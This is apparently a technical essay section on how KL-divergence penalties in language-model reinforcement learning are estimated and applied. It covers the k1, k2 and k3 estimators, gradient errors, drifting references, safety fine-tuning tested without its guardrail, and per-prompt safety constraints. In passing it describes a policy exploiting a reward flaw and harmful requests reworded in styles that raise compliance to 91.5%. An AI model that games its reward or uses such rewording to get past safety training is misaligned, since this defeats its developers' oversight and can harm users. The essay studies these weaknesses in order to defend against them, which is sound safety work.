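A PAC-Bayes guarantee covers new environments only if they come from the same distribution as the training environments. Similarly, the KL term in language-model training covers only the kinds of prompts on which the training code computes it. The code has to estimate the KL from samples, and some common ways of using the estimate penalise a different divergence or none at all.

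### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

The exact KL divergence between two language models is a sum over every possible answer, and there are too many answers to evaluate. Training code therefore samples answers from the learned policy and adds up an estimate for each token. Let z be the token's probability under the learned policy divided by its probability under the reference. The table shows the three usual estimators and their values for the robot from the first section, which pushes 50% of the time while its reference pushes 1% of the time. The true KL for the robot is 1.61 nats.

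| Estimator | Formula | Value when the robot pushes | Value when it waits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | ln z | 3.91 | −0.68 | 1.61 |
| k2 | (ln z)²/2 | 7.65 | 0.23 | 3.94 |
| k3 | ln z + 1/z − 1 | 2.93 | 0.30 | 1.61 |

The averages of k1 and k3 equal the true KL, while k2 is accurate only if the two policies are close. A single k1 value can be negative, although the KL never is. The extra term in k3 averages to zero and keeps every k3 value at or above zero. In this example, it also cancels part of the variation in ln z.

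If the learned policy almost never produces an output that the reference often produces, 1/z can be enormous and k3 becomes much noisier than k1. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, compared a small GPT-2 model before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews. With one sample for each of 512 prompts, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3, applied to whole reviews, gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54.

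Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of k3 to numerical instability, but missing samples could also explain it. The gap of 0.48 nats means that 1/z averaged 0.52 in the samples instead of its expected value of 1. This would happen if the samples contained few of the negative reviews that the original model often wrote.

Most training code applies k3 to single tokens, where the ratios are less extreme. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studies diffusion language models, which do not write from left to right, and estimates their KL over whole answers. It found k3 unstable for whole answers and used k2 instead.

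A better estimate takes little extra computation, because the model has already computed a probability for each possible next token at every position. The code can use these probabilities to calculate each step's KL exactly, instead of using only the sampled token. Only the text leading up to each step is still random. Using this method, Amini and colleagues estimated the KL at 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.11. They then trained 18 models with the exact calculation and 18 with k1, using a range of penalty coefficients. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL, 76% were trained with the exact calculation.

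### Gradients that penalise the wrong divergence

An accurate estimate of the KL can still give training the wrong gradient. Changing the weights changes both the estimator's value for each sampled answer and how likely the policy is to sample that answer. If the code adds the estimator directly to the training loss, automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients, accounts for the change in value but misses the change in sampling. Tang and Munos (2025) work out the effect on each estimator in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

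Differentiating k1 gives ∇ln π(y), where y is the sampled token. The reference probability drops out because it does not depend on the weights being trained. The average of this gradient is Σ π(y) ∇ln π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the penalty only adds noise to the training gradient.

Differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient on average, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of KL(reference‖learned) on average, whereas the code reports KL(learned‖reference). For the robot, the true KL rises at a rate of 4.6 nats per unit of probability moved to pushing, but the k3 gradient gives a rate of 2.0. If the probability of pushing under the reference were one in a million, the correct rate would be 13.8, but the k3 rate would still be 2.0.

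This can remove most of the protection against rare answers. With a penalty on KL(reference‖learned), the optimal policy is

optimum(y) = β · reference(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take the first section's example, in which one answer in a million exploits a flaw and scores 1 while all others score 0. With β = 0.1, the intended penalty lets the optimal policy give that answer 2.2% of the time. With the reversed penalty, it gives the answer 90% of the time. If the answer were a thousand times rarer under the reference, the first figure would fall to 0.002% and the second would stay at 90%. Training might never discover so rare an answer, but the reversed penalty would do little to hold it back if it did.

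These formulas treat an answer as a single choice. For a sequence, a correct gradient must also account for how each token affects the KL of later steps. Older RLHF practice does this by subtracting k1 from the reward, since reinforcement learning credits each token with the rewards that follow it. GRPO instead adds the KL estimate to the loss, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Tang and Munos show that token-level losses of this kind capture at best part of the gradient of the sequence KL.

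In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with k1 and k3 in each position. The middle column below shows which divergence each version penalises when there is only one choice to make.

| Version | Divergence penalised | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | KL(learned‖reference) | stable |
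| k1 in the loss | none | unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | KL(learned‖reference) − KL(reference‖learned) | partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | KL(reference‖learned) | stable |

The formula for k3 in the reward may explain the collapses. A policy can make that difference arbitrarily negative by no longer giving answers that the reference often gives, so the penalty can reward moving away from the reference. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapses more generally to high bias and variance in the gradient.

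Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward produced better models than k3 in the loss. For Qwen with β = 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. For Llama, the improvements were 16% and 4%. These tests measured capability, so they do not show which version better preserves safety.

The choice between the correct KL gradient and k3 in the loss may matter little when the policies stay close. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, and both methods gave similar reward at the same KL. They suggest that the two directions of KL were nearly equal in this range. When they instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match one with 70 billion parameters, starting from a large KL, the correct token-level gradient reduced the KL steadily, k3 in the loss reduced it little, and the full sequence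 gradient reduced it fastest.

Large training runs often learn from answers that a slightly older version of the policy wrote, which biases the gradient of k2 as well, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects k3 by multiplying it by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled. If the code also differentiates this ratio, the gradient of each token's KL is correct, because the policy that chose the tokens no longer depends on the weights being trained. This gradient still omits the token's effect on later tokens.

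### Keeping, dropping or moving the reference

Published training recipes differ in whether they use the KL term. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes k3 in its GRPO objective, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the term in corrected form. *DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for training models that reason with tools, also includes the KL term in its printed objective, but its table of settings lists the coefficient as 0.0, so no KL penalty held the model near its reference, despite the formula.

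PPO-style clipping compares the current policy with the version that generated the latest answers. *DeepTool* describes it as a way to prevent excessive deviation from the reference policy, but the loss written out in the paper makes only one update per batch. Clipping has no effect in that case, and nothing else in the loss limits the distance from the original model.

A positive coefficient can still give a very weak guarantee. Shah and colleagues used β = 0.005 in experiments where the policy learned from answers by older versions of itself. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first section's limit for a penalised policy is then 200 nats, which is far too high to rule out any accident of practical interest. With k3 in the loss, even this limit does not apply to KL(learned‖reference). The KL term did stabilise training in cases where it was unstable without a penalty, so a developer might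 keep the term for reasons unrelated to safety.

Some training methods change the reference policy during training. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of the policy as the reference, and Shah and colleagues note that regularly resetting the reference can close the performance gap between training with and without a KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also measures the KL between the current policy and the one that generated the answers, and leaves poorly rewarded answers out of an update if that KL is too large. These methods limit how quickly the policy changes, but like the trust regions in the second section, they allow it to drift any distance from the original model over a long run.

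### Prompts outside the penalty

A fixed reference and a correct gradient do not determine which prompts the KL penalty covers. Latif and colleagues analyze a model trained with a guardrail, a system message instructing it to refuse harmful requests. The model was tested without this message because users of an open model may leave it out.

For a small change u in the model's weights, the average KL on the training prompts is approximately

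KL ≈ ½ uᵀFu,

where F is the Fisher information matrix. It records how strongly each direction of change in the weights affects the answers to those prompts, with the guardrail present. If a direction hardly affects those answers, the weights can move a long way in it at little cost in KL. The same movement may greatly change the answers to other prompts.

Suppose an update changes log-probabilities 30 times as much in plain chat as with the guardrail. The KL grows with the square of the change, so 0.001 nats with the guardrail would mean roughly 0.9 nats without it. The risk comes from update directions that have a small effect on the training prompts and a large effect elsewhere. A direction with no effect on the training answers is less worrying, because it cannot change the training reward, so gradient training does not push the model along it.

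By Pinsker's inequality, a mean KL of κ per answer limits the change in a judge's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, to √(κ/2), but only for the prompts and format over which κ is averaged. In the GRPO run of Latif and colleagues, the logged mean stayed below about 0.0019 per token. The answers were nearly 800 tokens long, so the total is up to 1.5 nats per answer, and the unsafe rate could change by up to 87 percentage points. Using the per-token mean as κ would incorrectly give a limit of 3 points. The 87-point limit assumes that the log is an accurate estimate, which it was not, and it applies only with the guardrail, so the logged values give no limit for plain chat.

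A developer could compute the KL on plain-chat prompts by sampling answers to them. This requires no reward model or safety labels, so the KL penalty could also cover many more kinds of prompts than the reward does. Even with a broad mixture of prompts, the penalty would protect the rarer types poorly, because the mean KL can be low while the KL on a few of those types is high.

### Safety training tested without its guardrail

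Latif and colleagues tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, refuse harmful requests more often. One run used GRPO with a penalty, weighted by β = 0.04, on KL divergence from the starting model. Two others used evolution strategies, testing 30 randomly altered copies of the model at each step and moving the weights towards the copies that scored best. One of these two also had an anchor that pulled every weight back towards its starting value.

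All three runs trained with the guardrail for 300 steps. The researchers evaluated each run's step-150 checkpoint, which had the highest reward on a separate set of prompts. For the safety test, they removed the guardrail and sampled eight responses to each of 200 harmful requests. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each response contained substantive harmful help in its visible reasoning or final answer.

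| Model | Training prompts | Unsafe responses | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 1,000 | 15.2% | 88.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 30 | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| Evolution strategies with the anchor | 30 | 9.9% | 92.5% |

GRPO had the highest average training reward of the three, but its unsafe rate without the guardrail was almost the same as the starting model's (95% interval for the difference, −1.9 to +1.6 points). It solved ten fewer of the 200 mathematics problems, mostly because it gave no final answer, although chance could explain the drop (p = 0.052). Exploratory GRPO runs with 30 to 800 training prompts had unsafe rates of 16.6% to 23.7%, all above the starting model's. Their settings may not have matched, so they are weak evidence that narrower training made the model less safe.

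These results do not show that KL penalties fail to preserve safety, because Latif and colleagues did not run GRPO without the penalty, and GRPO differed from the other methods in its data and amount of training. The clearest comparison is between the two runs with evolution strategies, which differed only in the anchor. The anchor lowered the unsafe rate by 3.8 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.1).

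The anchor treats all directions in the weights alike, so unlike the KL penalty it does not depend on which prompts training uses. Using it to bound the unsafe rate requires knowing how fast that rate can change as the weights move, which nobody measured. Each method had only one training run. The same judge supplied the training reward and the test results, and the researchers had used the test prompts to check earlier runs.

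Latif and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off, keeping the weights fixed. Thinking raised the share of unsafe final answers at all four model sizes, for example from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion parameters, though the rise from 18.3% to 20.0% at the largest size could be chance. Because the weights did not change, the KL divergence from the original model is zero within each mode. Staying close to a reference model therefore gives less protection in formats where the reference itself is less safe.

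They also reworded harmful requests in 20 styles. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those in the most effective style. An attacker can choose the style, so an average KL over the original wording is a poor guide to what the attacker can achieve. VibeThinker-3B's compliance rate in its worst style was 58.8% before training with the anchor and 23.4% after.

### Safety on average and safety on each prompt

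A limit on the average across prompts still allows large regressions, even on some prompts that training covers. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, measure how far fine-tuning lowers the log-probability of a recorded safe answer to each prompt. They prove that a limit of μ on the average drop allows a drop greater than τ on any fraction of prompts below μ/τ. The proof assigns a drop just above τ to that fraction and zero to the rest. With an average limit of 0.1 nats, the log-probability could drop by more than 2 nats on nearly 5% of the prompts, making the safe answer less than one-seventh as likely as before.

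The average KL over prompts can be small even when a few prompts have a large KL. But the KL on a prompt is never negative, so if the average is μ, at most a fraction μ/τ of prompts can have a KL of τ or more. An average change in log-probability can be near zero even if every prompt changes a lot, because gains offset losses. For example, if half the prompts gain 2 nats and the other half lose 2 nats, the average change is zero.

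Entesari and Fazlyab therefore limit the fraction of prompts with a large drop. In their main experiments, no more than 5% may drop by more than 0.1 nats. Gradient training cannot work with a count of violations, so they replace each prompt's contribution to the count with a smooth overestimate,

max(1 + 10 · (drop − 0.1), 0).

With these settings, the expression simplifies to ten times the drop, or zero if the safe answer became more likely. The constraint then requires the average drop to be at most 0.005 nats, with gains counted as zero. The working method therefore still controls an average, but improvements on easy prompts cannot offset failures on others. When an ordinary update would risk violating the constraint, the method makes the smallest correction that avoids this. Its guarantee assumes exact gradients, but training estimates them from small batches.

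Entesari and Fazlyab trained each of three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Qwen-3.5-4B) on 5,000 safe answers, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half from an ordinary task and half harmful. They tested safety on 700 new harmful prompts and report that their method consistently outperformed earlier defences.

The constraint does not bound the rate of harmful answers, because it covers only one recorded answer per prompt. Suppose the reference gives that exact answer 1% of the time. A drop of 0.1 nats in its log-probability leaves it at about 0.9%, but the constraint does not restrict the other 99% of the model's output, which could change from refusals to harmful instructions. A limit on KL(learned‖reference) for each prompt would restrict that change, because this KL is computed over every possible answer.
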